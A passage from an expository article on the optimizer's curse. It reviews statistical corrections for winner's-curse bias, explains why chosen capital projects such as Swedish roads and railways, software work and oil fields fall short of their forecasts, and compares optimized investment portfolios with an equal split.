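Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. No method was best on every criterion. Cross-fitting best predicted the chosen treatment's outcome when the treatments were similar. When they were far apart, the uncorrected average predicted it best, presumably because the winner is then nearly always the better treatment and a correction mostly adds noise. To minimize regret, Berman and colleagues recommend the uncorrected averages whenever the treatments differ at all, because regret depends only on which treatment is chosen, and using all the data gives the best chance of choosing well.

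They also point out that removing the bias tends to make the estimate more variable. A firm that wants strong evidence before it replaces a well-tested web page with a new one may then no longer be able to tell when the new page is better.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed a correction that uses all the data both to choose and to evaluate. It starts from the fact that the winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, or it wouldn't have won. The analyst therefore treats it as a draw from only the part of the bell curve above the runner-up, and looks for the true value that would make such a draw equally likely to be higher or lower than the one observed. For independent normal errors, the correction depends on how far ahead the winner is:

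| Winner's lead, in standard errors | Reduction in its estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |

The first rows look sensible, since a clear winner needs little correction, but the last row does not. Two equally good options produce an average overstatement of only 0.56 standard errors, so hardly anyone would cut a forecast by 6.8 standard errors because the top two estimates were close. The corrected estimate is too high exactly as often as it is too low, but when the top two are close it can be far too low.

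*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) expresses the same weakness in terms of p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if a treatment had no effect. At the 10% level, the analyst can conclude that the winner works only if its p-value is less than a tenth of the runner-up's. Two treatments with p-values of 0.001 and 0.005 would normally both count as strong successes, but the analyst can't confirm that the first works because its p-value is a fifth of the second's.

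This approach also produces confidence intervals with infinite expected length, according to a proof cited in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024). Andrews and colleagues' *hybrid* method limits their length by combining the approach with intervals wide enough to cover every option at once. But the hybrid method needs roughly normal errors with a known or estimable covariance, and Berman and colleagues found its intervals wider than necessary.

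Zrnic and Fithian have a method for narrowing the wide intervals. At the 95% level, an interval for one option chosen in advance extends 1.96 standard errors either way. To cover 1,000 options at once, the standard adjustment divides the permitted error rate equally among them, which widens each interval to 4.06 standard errors either way. This is wider than necessary if 990 of the options are so poor that they could hardly have won. Their method, the *zoom correction*, divides almost all of the error rate among the options that could plausibly have won. With ten such options, the interval extends about 2.8 standard errors, and with one option far ahead of the rest, it approaches 1.96. The interval also extends less far above the winner's estimate than below it, which is appropriate if the estimate is probably too high.

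The zoom correction works however the options' errors are related, as long as the analyst can bound the size of each error. It also extends to the top k options, so it is useful to someone who plans to draw from them instead of taking the first. But it only gives a range for the winner's value. Because it doesn't re-rank the options, a wide interval can give a firm reason not to go ahead but can't identify a better project.

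### Corrections that change the choice

The *Optimizer's Information Criterion* can change the choice, at least between different ways of making a decision. It builds on the formula Iyengar and colleagues derived for the bias when decisions are on a continuous scale. Their criterion estimates the bias from the data and removes it, much as the Akaike Information Criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models, penalizes models with many parameters.

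In the earlier example of guessing a number from ten observations, the guess had an average penalty of 0.9 on the old data and 1.1 on new data. The correction adds 2/n times the measured penalty, giving 1.08. Cross-validation, the usual alternative, repeatedly holds back some of the data for testing. With five batches, each guess uses only eight observations, so the estimate is slightly too high, at 1.125. Leaving out one observation at a time gives 1.11 but requires solving the problem ten times, which is trivial here but slow when each solution is a large optimization. The correction needs only one solution, though the analyst must be able to calculate how the penalty and the decision respond to small changes in the data.

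Iyengar and colleagues tested the new criterion on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The portfolio rule had a caution setting, which determined how large a difference between the real distribution of returns and the data it allowed for. Past performance made the portfolios look less risky than they were, and five-fold cross-validation made them look riskier. The new criterion estimated the risk accurately enough to identify the best setting. It can change the ranking of rules because their biases differ in size. Past performance usually overstates a rule more when the rule adapts more closely to the data, so that rule receives a larger correction, as a noisy project does.

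Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, object that most corrections only fix the evaluation. If a hospital's new rule for assigning treatments is no better than current practice, a corrected estimate shows this but doesn't supply a better rule. They therefore take the later test into account when choosing the rule. The test reweights outcomes under current practice by how much more or less often the new rule would have made each decision. If the new rule differs greatly from current practice, the test relies on a few heavily weighted cases, so the measured improvement is noisy. Bastani and colleagues look for rules that balance the expected improvement against its expected *z-score*, the improvement divided by its standard error.

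The rule with the highest z-score has a simple form when there is one treatment and a control group. It starts from current practice and raises or lowers each patient's chance of treatment in proportion to the expected benefit divided by the variance of the estimate of that benefit, stopping when the chance reaches 0 or 1. Suppose two patients currently get a treatment by coin toss and would benefit equally, but the first patient's outcomes have ten times the standard deviation of the second's. The rule treats the second patient for certain and the first with a probability of 50.5%. Compared with treating both for certain, it gives up almost half of the expected improvement but raises the z-score from 2 to about 10.

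This is a form of mild optimization, and Bastani and colleagues derive it from the need to pass a test. Every rule on their frontier is partly random, except the one that maximizes expected benefit. The theory assumes that the patients' expected benefits are known, so the cautious rule's loss of expected benefit is real in this calculation. In practice a predictive model has to estimate those benefits, and part of the apparent loss may be of benefit that never existed. In simulations with estimated benefits, the method found improvements that passed the test in cases where ordinary optimization failed.

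## Why do chosen capital projects fall short of their forecasts?

Firms and ministries choose capital projects, such as factories, railways and oil platforms, in much the same way. Departments propose projects, analysts forecast the costs and benefits, and the proposals with the best forecasts get funded until the budget runs out or the forecast return falls below a minimum (the *hurdle rate*). The finished projects often cost more or earn less than forecast. The optimizer's curse would cause this even if every forecast were honest and unbiased.

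Suppose a firm receives many proposals whose true returns average 8% a year, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The forecasts have errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The firm approves every project with a forecast return above 13%. If both distributions are normal, the results are:

| | Share of proposals | Average forecast return | Average true return | Average shortfall, in points |
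|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 16% | 15.6% | 10.7% | 4.9 |
| Rejected | 84% | 6.6% | 7.5% | −0.9 |
| All | 100% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0 |

The average approved project doesn't reach the hurdle it was forecast to clear. The rejected projects would have done slightly better than forecast, but nobody can observe this because they are never built. An auditor who checked only finished projects would find that about 96% of them fell short of their forecasts, even though the forecasters guess too low as often as too high across all proposals.

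The hurdle is still useful, because proposals picked at random would earn 8%, which is 2.7 points less than the approved projects actually earn and 7.6 points less than their forecasts. If the firm responded to disappointing projects by raising the hurdle to 16%, the average true return of the approved projects would rise to 11.6%, but the shortfall would grow to 6.5 points.

Brown made this argument in a two-page 1974 note on the "apparent" bias in forecasts of net revenue. Rasmusen (1992) traces how the idea developed. Smidt made the same observation in 1979, and Miller used examples to suggest that managers should deliberately lean towards conservative figures. Overvalued projects are more likely to be selected, so the sum of the estimates for a firm's portfolio tends to exceed what the portfolio delivers (Kettunen, 2017). Funding more projects mainly makes the average shortfall more predictable,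 rather than making the errors cancel out.

Harrison and March (1984) extended the argument from capital budgeting to organizational decisions in general. They likewise predicted more disappointment when there are more alternatives and the forecasts are noisier. These two can easily rise together, because a ministry that invites more proposals has less time to study each one.

Replacing the forecasters won't remove this disappointment, because ordinary good practice produces it. An organization that judges managers by how closely results match forecasts also gives them an incentive to compare fewer options. A manager who considered only one option will look more reliable than one who compared twenty, even if the second manager found a better project.

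### Selection, optimism or misrepresentation

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, whose papers dominate the literature on cost overruns, rejects honest error as an explanation. In 2009 he argued that if forecasts were wrong only because the future is hard to predict, the errors would scatter more evenly around zero. His earlier papers mainly blame *strategic misrepresentation*, in which promoters understate costs and exaggerate benefits to win approval. Several later ones put more weight on optimism, including the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to base a forecast on how a plan should go instead of how similar plans went.

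*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that Flyvbjerg's scatter argument doesn't work. In its model, a forecast depends on a project's true payoff and on random noise, and politics or chance can also affect the decision. If forecasts are unbiased across all proposals, and a better forecast makes approval even slightly more likely, the approved projects fall short of their forecasts on average. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that this refutes Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

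The three explanations do make different predictions. The table shows what each would predict if it were the only cause.

| | Selection | Optimism | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected projects, if someone had built them | Better than forecast on average | Worse than forecast | Worse than forecast, if their promoters also wanted approval |
| Projects that faced no competition | No average shortfall | The same shortfall | Little shortfall, since promoters gain little by lying |
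| Size and spread of errors | Noisier forecasts lead to larger shortfalls | Shortfalls can be large even if the errors are all alike | Shortfalls depend on who gains from approval |

Rejected projects would provide the best test, but their outcomes are almost never known. Eliasson and Fosgerau derive a prediction that can be tested on finished projects alone. If the noise is unrelated to true value, selection should cause the largest overestimates among the projects that turn out worst. In the example above, a project truly worth 7% gets approved only if its forecast is at least 6 points too high. The forecasts for such approved projects are 7.8 points too high on average, compared with 3.2 points for approved projects truly worth 13%. Optimism that added the same amount to every forecast wouldn't cause this pattern by itself. But the pattern is only suggestive, because forecasters who keep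 all their figures close to the average would also overrate bad projects and underrate good ones.

Detecting misrepresentation requires a different comparison. Arbuzov takes a test that economists use to detect discrimination and applies it to any approval threshold. Suppose one department inflates its forecasts by 5 points, another is honest, and the true returns of their proposals have the same distribution. Among projects that only just clear the hurdle, those from the first department will return less on average. The difference is 5 points times the reliability of the forecasts, or 1.8 points with the example's reliability of 0.36. If the departments' proposals differ in average quality, the gap can't be attributed to inflation alone. Comparing all approved projects instead of the marginal ones can also mislead.

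### Roads and railways

Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated how large the selection effect could be, using the 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest ratio of estimated benefits to estimated costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects cost about 15% more than forecast on average, and their benefits were overestimated by a similar amount. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to about 30%.

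Tougher competition made the effect larger. Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list ten times to get 4,610 candidates and selected a tenth of them. With errors of 40%, the average cost overrun was almost 40%. A survey of 21 studies of real projects found average overruns between 0% and 50%, so selection can produce overruns as large as the real ones.

The simulation could understate or overstate the effect. Official figures already contain errors, so the projects' true values are probably more alike than the simulation assumes, which would make the real effect larger. But real governments don't follow the ranking strictly, which would make it smaller. Some studies of Swedish and Norwegian road planning found that benefit-cost ratios had little or no influence on decisions. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that costs nearly always matter because money is scarce. They add that planners drop many ideas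 before anyone publishes a forecast, so even a project that looks unique has usually been chosen over others.

Later Swedish data show that costs rise mostly before construction starts. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, tracked 292 projects from successive national plans. A project's estimated cost rose by almost 60% on average between its first inclusion in the plan and when it was ready to start, even after adjustment for rising construction prices. In a separate, partly overlapping set of 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost exceeded the estimate at the go-ahead decision by only 4% on average, with a median overrun of 1%.

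Projects compete mainly to enter the plan. They are supposed to face further decisions later, but each revision of the plan usually drops only a few projects, and often none. Estimates rise a lot after the initial competition and very little after the later stage, when few projects are dropped, as we would expect if selection causes the underestimates. The accuracy of the late estimates is also evidence against the engineers having a general tendency to underestimate, because that tendency should have made the late estimates too low as well.

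This doesn't settle what went wrong with the early estimates. They are made when the design is still vague and nobody has tested the soil. Projects also grow once they are in the plan, partly because municipalities whose cooperation is essential can demand extras. Eliasson sees little reason for the Swedish Transport Administration to lie, since its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. A project's local beneficiaries do have a motive. The government also sometimes orders the agency to include a project in the plan before anyone has assessed it properly.

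The distribution of the cost increases suggests another cause. Costs rose by 20% or less in half of the projects and by less than 50% in three quarters, but a minority with enormous increases pulled the average up to almost 60%. The most common change was close to zero. Eliasson infers from this that early estimates reflect the most likely cost, not the average. For example, a tunnel might cost $100 million in eight cases out of ten and $300 million in the other two, when the rock is bad. An engineer who reports the most likely cost will say $100 million, but the average is $140 million. Tunnels like this would overrun by 40% on average even without selection, optimism or deceit.

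A skewed distribution also helps to explain why experts disagree about how common overruns are. *Cost Overruns of Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2021) disputes earlier findings that overruns are more common than underruns. Even if it is right, the average overrun could still be large, because a few projects cost several times their estimates and no project can cost less than zero. Average overruns in the studies that Eliasson cites range from 8% for Norwegian roads to 135% for roads funded by American development aid. Measured overruns also depend on the baseline, and are usually higher when costs are compared with an early estimate than with a late one.

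### Software and oil

Software provides a better test because several people can do the same job. Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, had software professionals estimate a set of tasks and then complete them. His slides for *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)* describe 20 developers who all did the same five tasks. The lower a developer's estimate, the higher the risk that the work would take longer than estimated. Every developer did the work regardless of their estimate, so nobody could win a contract by estimating low. The experiment therefore also shows how the developers a client would have turned down performed, which is missing from other studies. A client who picked the lowest estimates would have suffered overruns even though the developers had no reason to lie.

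Jørgensen's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* reports that software projects overrun by about 30% on average and that estimates have hardly improved since the 1980s. The consulting firm Standish Group has reported a dramatic improvement, but Jørgensen thinks the apparent improvement is probably due to too many problem projects in the firm's early surveys.

Jørgensen's slides cite a 2012 review which found that in-house projects, where no client chooses between providers, have no overrun on average. This is evidence against a strong general optimism among developers. But it doesn't establish whether overruns on other projects come from selection or misrepresentation, because a provider who isn't bidding for a contract also has no reason to quote too little. In-house projects may also have to compete for approval within their own company.

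Jørgensen also studied almost 800,000 small projects on vworker.com, a website where clients hired programmers. Among programmers of equal skill, one whose price was 25% below average was 9% more likely to fail, which meant the client cancelled the project or rated the work poor or worse. Low bidders may have misunderstood the job or been cutting corners, and Jørgensen found that CVs, client ratings and multiple-choice skill tests weren't enough to tell which. Large, realistic tests worked better, as did "trialsourcing", in which the client asks candidates to deliver a small part of the system before choosing one.

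In the oil industry, most of the evidence concerns forecasts of how much oil a field will produce. *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias* (2022) found only three published studies of such forecasts. In one, fields had produced about 80% of the planned amount after four years. Another, *Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues), compared forecasts made at the final investment decision for 32 fields on the Norwegian continental shelf with what the fields then produced. The forecasts were too high, and the ranges around them were too narrow.

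Selection can make forecasters look overconfident when they aren't. Suppose the firm in the first example gives each forecast a range that contains the true return for 80% of all proposals. The true return falls below the range for 10% of all proposals but for 45% of approved projects, and almost no approved projects end up above it. An auditor looking only at approved projects would conclude that the ranges were far too narrow, even though their width is exactly right for the full set of proposals.

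The oil studies can't show how much of the shortfall comes from selection, because they cover only fields that companies chose to develop. According to the consulting firm Ryder Scott, Bratvold said that the study pointed to both cognitive and motivational biases without ranking them, but that company incentives may matter a good deal. Bratvold and colleagues contrast oil with weather forecasting, where a seven-day forecast is now as accurate as a five-day forecast was 22 years earlier. Weather forecasters learn whether every forecast was right, whereas an oil company learns this only for the fields it develops.

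### What reference-class forecasting can fix

The best-known remedy for overruns is *reference-class forecasting*, which Flyvbjerg has promoted and the British transport ministry uses. The planner finds a class of similar finished projects and calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its estimate. The planner then adds an *uplift* to the new project's estimate, large enough to reduce the risk of an overrun to an acceptable level. If the Swedish projects were the reference class, for example, adding 20% to an early estimate would leave about an even chance of an overrun, and adding 50% would leave about one chance in four. For estimates to match actual costs on average, the uplift would have to be almost 60%.

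The method doesn't require the planner to know why past projects overran, because the past figures include the effects of selection, optimism and lies alike. It also seems to work for budgeting. Eliasson cites a 2021 study by Park which found that overruns fell after Britain introduced it. (Norway achieved large reductions in a different way, by having outsiders check the initial estimates.)

But an uplift that is the same for every project can't improve the choice between them, for example when a ministry can build only one of two roads.

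| | Road A | Road B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast benefits | $300 million | $250 million |
| Forecast cost | $100 million | $100 million |
| Forecast benefit-cost ratio | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Ratio after a 55% uplift to costs | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| True cost | $200 million | $110 million |
| True benefit-cost ratio | 1.5 | 2.3 |

After the uplift, the two estimated costs add up to $310 million, which is the true total. But the uplift divides both ratios by the same number, so Road A still ranks first and the ministry still builds the wrong road. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that a uniform uplift never changes which projects win if the number of winners stays the same.

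A past shortfall is a good guide to future ones only if selection stays equally strict. The firm in the first example knows that its approved projects have earned 4.9 points less than forecast, so it might deduct 4.9 points from every new forecast. If it still approved the top 16% of proposals, the corrected forecasts for approved projects would be right on average. But if it keeps the hurdle at 13%, a project now needs an original forecast of 17.9%, which only about 2% of proposals have. This stricter selection favors forecasts with even larger errors, so the corrected forecasts for approved projects are still 2.6 points too high on average.

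Separate uplifts for different kinds of project can improve the choice if their past overruns really differ. Swedish railways cost on average 15% more at completion than in the last national plan before the go-ahead, and roads cost 9% more. Correcting for these overruns would lower a railway's benefit-cost ratio by about 5% relative to a road's. This would reverse only close decisions between the two, and it would not change how railways rank against each other. *Field features do not explain greenfield production forecasting bias* suggests that even setting separate uplifts may be difficult for oil fields. Schuyler and Nieman suggested in 2007 that oil companies should model the population from which their projects come and correct each estimate individually. This is the Bayesian shrinkage of the previous section, which can also change the ranking of projects of the same kind.

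Uplifts can also weaken cost control. Eliasson reports that Swedish project managers tend to treat the first estimate as a budget they can spend, and have little incentive to look for a cheaper design. An uplift of 60% would give more than three quarters of the projects money they don't need. He mentions an Italian study in which the authorities overestimated the money their projects would need and large overruns then occurred during construction, possibly because contractors took advantage of the generous reserves.

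Eliasson proposes investigating more projects than the government will build and delaying the final choice until the estimates are better. In the first example, suppose the firm waits until the standard deviation of its forecast errors has fallen from 4 points to 2, then approves the same share of proposals as before. The shortfall drops from 4.9 points to 1.7, and the average true return rises from 10.7% to 11.8%. An uplift would have left the return at 10.7%. The main obstacle to delaying the choice is political. Voters resent losing a road they think they were promised, and a town may already have built housing that depends on the road by the time its true cost is known.

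## Do optimized portfolios beat an equal split?

Market prices show the return on every asset, including those an investor passed over, whereas nobody finds out what a rejected railway would have cost. Researchers can therefore compare the portfolio that a model ranks best with one that uses no model, over the same months of real returns. The usual benchmark is the *equal split*, or 1/N rule, which puts the same share of the money into each of N assets.

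The standard model is *mean-variance optimization*, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It needs an expected return for each asset and a *covariance matrix*, a table containing each asset's variance and a measure of how closely each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, that means 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances. A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its assets' expected returns, and its risk is lower if the assets don't rise and fall together. The optimizer looks for the weights x that maximize

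x′μ − (γ/2) x′Σx,

where μ is the list of expected returns above a safe interest rate, Σ is the covariance matrix and γ is the investor's aversion to risk. The solution is x = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ. Some weights can be negative, which means that the investor *sells short*, borrowing an asset and selling it to buy more of the others. In practice, investors don't know μ or Σ and usually estimate both from past returns.

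### How a small error becomes a huge position

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example with two assets. Both have a true average return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. But if the investor estimates 9% for the first asset and 8% for the second, the optimizer puts 635% of the money into the first and shorts the second for 535%. It does this because the two assets move together, so buying the one with the higher estimated return and shorting the other looks like an almost riskless profit.

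The table shows what this investor expects and what they get. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation.

| | Optimizer | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled return | 14.4% | 8.5% |
| True return | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Standard deviation | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| Modelled Sharpe ratio | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| True Sharpe ratio | 0.31 | 0.40 |

The model estimates that switching from the optimized portfolio to an equal split lowers the Sharpe ratio by 0.13, but the switch actually raises it by 0.09. When the firm chose among ten equally noisy projects, it lost less value by passing over the top one than the model estimated, but it still lost some. Portfolios aren't equally noisy. The optimizer tends to pick portfolios with enormous offsetting positions, and an error in one expected return affects these far more than it affects an equal split.

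An error of one percentage point isn't unusual, either. With ten years of data, the estimated average return of one such asset has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Most of that error is common to both assets, but the estimated difference between their average returns still has a standard error of 0.9 points.

Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that this was the main problem with the method, because an optimizer tends to maximize the effects of errors in its inputs. It buys too much of the assets whose returns the investor has overestimated or whose risks the investor has underestimated, and too little of the others. Michaud warned that without limits on the weights the result could be worse than an equal split, although he still preferred optimization to many ad hoc methods. *Error Maximization*, a book chapter that treats the hypersensitivity of optimized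 portfolios as a fallacy, accepts this description of the bias and adds that including more assets usually makes the problem worse.

Mark Kritzman, one of the method's main defenders, argued in 2006 that "error maximization" was hype. Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman's article, pointed out that the case consisted of two examples. The two-asset portfolio shows when each of them could be right. If the investor can't sell short, the weights stay between 0% and 100%, and confusing two close substitutes is nearly harmless. The optimizer puts everything into the first asset, and the true Sharpe ratio is 0.400, compared with 0.401 for the equal split.

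### Fourteen models against no model

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, published by DeMiguel and colleagues in 2009, is the best-known test. It compared 14 models with the equal split on seven datasets of monthly returns. One model was the plain optimizer with past averages as inputs. The others included Bayesian corrections, portfolios that ignore expected returns and only minimize variance, versions without short sales, and mixtures of several rules. The assets were mostly broad groups of shares, such as industries or national markets. In the main tests, each model produced a new portfolio every month, based on returns from the previous 120 months.

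No model was consistently better than the equal split on Sharpe ratio, turnover (the amount of trading) or *certainty-equivalent return*, the risk-free return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. In the 2006 draft, the plain optimizer had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 on a set of American sector portfolios when tested on the same returns used to fit its weights. On new returns, its ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the equal split.

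In the international dataset, the optimizer at times put more than 1,000 times the investor's wealth into a single index. This was partly because the study rescaled the weights to add up to 100%, which greatly inflates them when the long and short positions nearly cancel. But DeMiguel and colleagues found similar results when they also let investors hold a safe asset, which makes the rescaling unnecessary.

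They also worked out how much data the optimizer would need. Suppose that the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, from M months of normally distributed data. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio. The optimized portfolio's certainty-equivalent return is then, on average,

(S² − N/M) / 2γ.

The same calculation gives an average *modelled* value of (S² + N/M) / 2γ, so the average disappointment is N/(γM). Half of this is regret, and the other half comes from judging the portfolio on the same data used to choose it, as in the earlier example of guessing a number from ten observations.

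With S_e for its Sharpe ratio, the equal split is worth S_e²/2γ if the investor puts the right total amount into it. The optimizer therefore wins on average only if M is greater than N/(S² − S_e²). Take 25 assets, monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 for the best portfolio and 0.12 for the equal split, and a γ of 5. With 120 months of data, the average values per month are:

| | Modelled value | True value |
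|---|---|---|
| Optimized portfolio | 2.31% | −1.86% |
| Equal split | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Truly best portfolio | 0.23% | 0.23% |

This investor would be better off leaving the money in the bank than following the optimizer. The optimizer would need 3,086 months of data, or 257 years, to beat the equal split. DeMiguel and colleagues get similar figures for the American stock market when the covariances are also unknown: about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50.

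Their formulas also show that estimating the expected returns does much more harm than estimating the covariances. In the example, an investor who knows the covariances and estimates only the expected returns needs 3,086 months of data. Estimating both raises this to about 3,240 months, while estimating only the covariances requires 152. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) calls this difference a central finding of the literature, and it is why so much later work concentrates on portfolios that only minimize variance.

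DeMiguel and colleagues use the equal split as a benchmark and say they aren't recommending it. They expect optimizers to do better when there are few assets, plenty of data, and a best portfolio that is far better than an equal split.

### The same test with newer data

Gelmini and Uberti repeated the study with returns up to 2023 in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (2024). The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for six datasets. The first column of results uses weights fitted in hindsight, and the others show tests on new returns after trading costs.

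| Dataset (number of assets) | Fitted in hindsight | Optimizer, last ten years of data | Optimizer, all past data | Optimizer, ten years, no short sales | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors (11) | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| US industries (11) | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| National markets (9) | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Market, size and value (3) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
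| Shares grouped by size and value (21) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| The same plus three factors (24) | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

DeMiguel and colleagues treat the hindsight figure as the optimizer's performance without estimation error, and its lead over the equal split as the loss from naive diversification. This overstates the optimizer's performance, because the weights benefit from whatever luck those returns contained. The lead is therefore closer to the modelled loss from choosing the equal split than to the true loss, which is the optimizer's lead on new returns.

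With ten years of data, the equal split beat the optimized portfolio in four of the six datasets. In the other two, the optimized portfolio did better, but by only 26% and 45% of the modelled margin. When the optimizer used all past data, its portfolio did better in four datasets, by 31% to 64% of the modelled margin. Some of the shortfall comes from market changes and trading costs rather than selection.

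The other rules from the original study beat the equal split by a statistically significant margin, at the 10% level, in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from five in that study. About seven such wins would occur by chance if every rule were exactly as good as the equal split, so some of the wins are probably real. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the improvement to more volatile markets. But they found no rule that won on every dataset and measure, even with the longer data windows.

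### Is the optimizer at fault, or the forecasts?

Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied to DeMiguel and colleagues in 2010. In an interview with White for the website Top1000funds, Page said that no thoughtful investor would blindly extrapolate average returns from a sample as short as 60 months. The three built more than 50,000 optimized portfolios from 1,028 data series, and these usually beat the equal split on new returns.

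Reasonable Deviations' *In Defense of Optimisation*, a reader's summary of the article, lists the three sets of return forecasts the article used. The first assumed the same expected return for every asset, so the optimizer only minimized variance. The second gave each asset a long-run risk premium, and the third averaged all the data available up to that point. The optimizer also capped each asset's weight, although portfolios rarely reached the cap.

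The argument defends optimization in general, because an optimizer given sensible beliefs combines them correctly. The 2009 study doesn't contradict that. But the evidence mostly supports corrected optimization. Giving every asset the same expected return is the extreme case of shrinkage, and using a long-run premium also discards most of the recent differences that a plain optimizer would act on.

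Investors can prefer the equal split without believing that all information about returns and risks is worthless, although Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) repeat their claim to the contrary in *In Defense of Optimization*. In the example with 25 assets, the best portfolio is worth more than 1.5 times as much as the equal split, so there is something to learn. But ten years of returns contain so little of that information that the ideal mixture of the two rules would keep only about 4% of the optimizer's departures from an equal split, and would gain 0.003 percentage points a month. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) makes the related point that an equal split can beat the estimated optimum while being far from the true one.

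*In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, by Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, also defends the optimizer itself, but for investors who can forecast. It finds that even modest forecasting ability makes mean-variance optimization substantially better than an equal split, and that such investors gain from considering more assets. This reverses the usual effect of adding assets, presumably because each new one gives a skilled forecaster another chance to use the skill. The finding is little help to an investor who can't tell skill from luck in past forecasts.

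### Limits on weights and corrected covariances

Other replies try to repair the plain optimizer rather than defend it. One repair is to ban short sales, which has the same effect as changing the inputs. In the two-asset example, the ban keeps the second asset's weight at zero. An unrestricted optimizer would choose the same portfolio if the investor raised the second forecast from 8% to 8.91%, which removes most of the mistaken difference between the two forecasts.

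Jagannathan and Ma (2002), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, proved a similar result for portfolios that minimize variance. Banning short sales is equivalent to lowering the estimated covariances of the assets that the optimizer would otherwise short. Those assets seemed to move most closely with the others, so their covariances are more likely to be overestimates. The ban can therefore reduce risk even when the true best portfolio includes short positions. With the ban in place, the ordinary covariance matrix did as well as more refined estimates.

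In Gelmini and Uberti's results, banning short sales improved the ten-year optimizer in the four datasets where it had done worse than the equal split, and hurt it in the two where it had done better. In the last dataset, the ban cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to 0.22, so most of the optimizer's advantage there came from short positions. Limiting the weights is a form of mild optimization, and here it greatly reduced actual performance. The restricted optimizer still had a higher Sharpe ratio than the equal split in five of the six datasets, though only two of these differences were statistically significant.

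The Bayesian corrections in the 2009 study did worse, perhaps because they corrected too little. In the example with 25 assets, an investor who shrinks towards holding cash should keep only about a tenth of each position, which raises the average value from −1.86% to 0.02% a month. In the 2006 draft, one Bayesian rule kept between 34% and 69% of the estimated differences in expected returns, and it performed only slightly better than the plain optimizer.

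Correcting the covariances matters most when there are many assets. If an investor minimizes variance across 60 assets using 120 months of normally distributed returns, the portfolio's measured variance is on average half the lowest attainable variance, and its true variance is twice that lowest value. The measured variance is too low because the optimizer selects combinations of assets whose returns happened to cancel out in the past. *Zero Variance Portfolio* (2026) studies the extreme case in which assets outnumber months. At least one portfolio then has zero measured variance, although its true variance can't be below the lowest attainable.

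In *Nonlinear Shrinkage of the Covariance Matrix for Portfolio Selection*, Ledoit and Wolf (2017) proposed a correction for this situation. Their earlier method, linear shrinkage, moved the whole covariance matrix towards a simpler one by a single percentage. The newer method has one adjustable parameter per asset, so it can correct the most misleading combinations of assets more than the rest. They show that it is the best choice for portfolio selection in very large samples when the number of assets is similar to the number of observations. This result supports only corrected optimization, and better covariance estimates can't make up for bad estimates of expected returns.

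Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly refines these corrections. *On Reference-Regulated Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes a 2025 method for estimating a portfolio's Sharpe ratio on new data, which lets an investor choose the amount of shrinkage without relying on the inflated in-sample ratio. *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2026) still finds that the plain optimizer's portfolio typically performs very differently from sample to sample.

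Selection can also make the corrections look better than they are. Researchers have published many rules that beat the equal split, usually on a handful of datasets, and a rule that loses is less likely to be published. To avoid relying on so few datasets, Li compared 13 such rules with the equal split on many datasets and judged each by its combined results.

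## Can an accurate model promise gains that do not exist?

A hospital never learns how a patient would have done on a different treatment, and an employment office never learns whether a different course would have got someone a job. This makes it hard to judge a *policy*, a rule that uses each person's characteristics to choose a treatment, price or place for them. Analysts usually fit a model that predicts outcomes from people's characteristics and the decisions made about them, find the policy with the best predicted outcomes, and report its predicted improvement over past practice. This is called *model-based evaluation* because the model fills in the outcomes that nobody observed.

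### Judging a policy without a model

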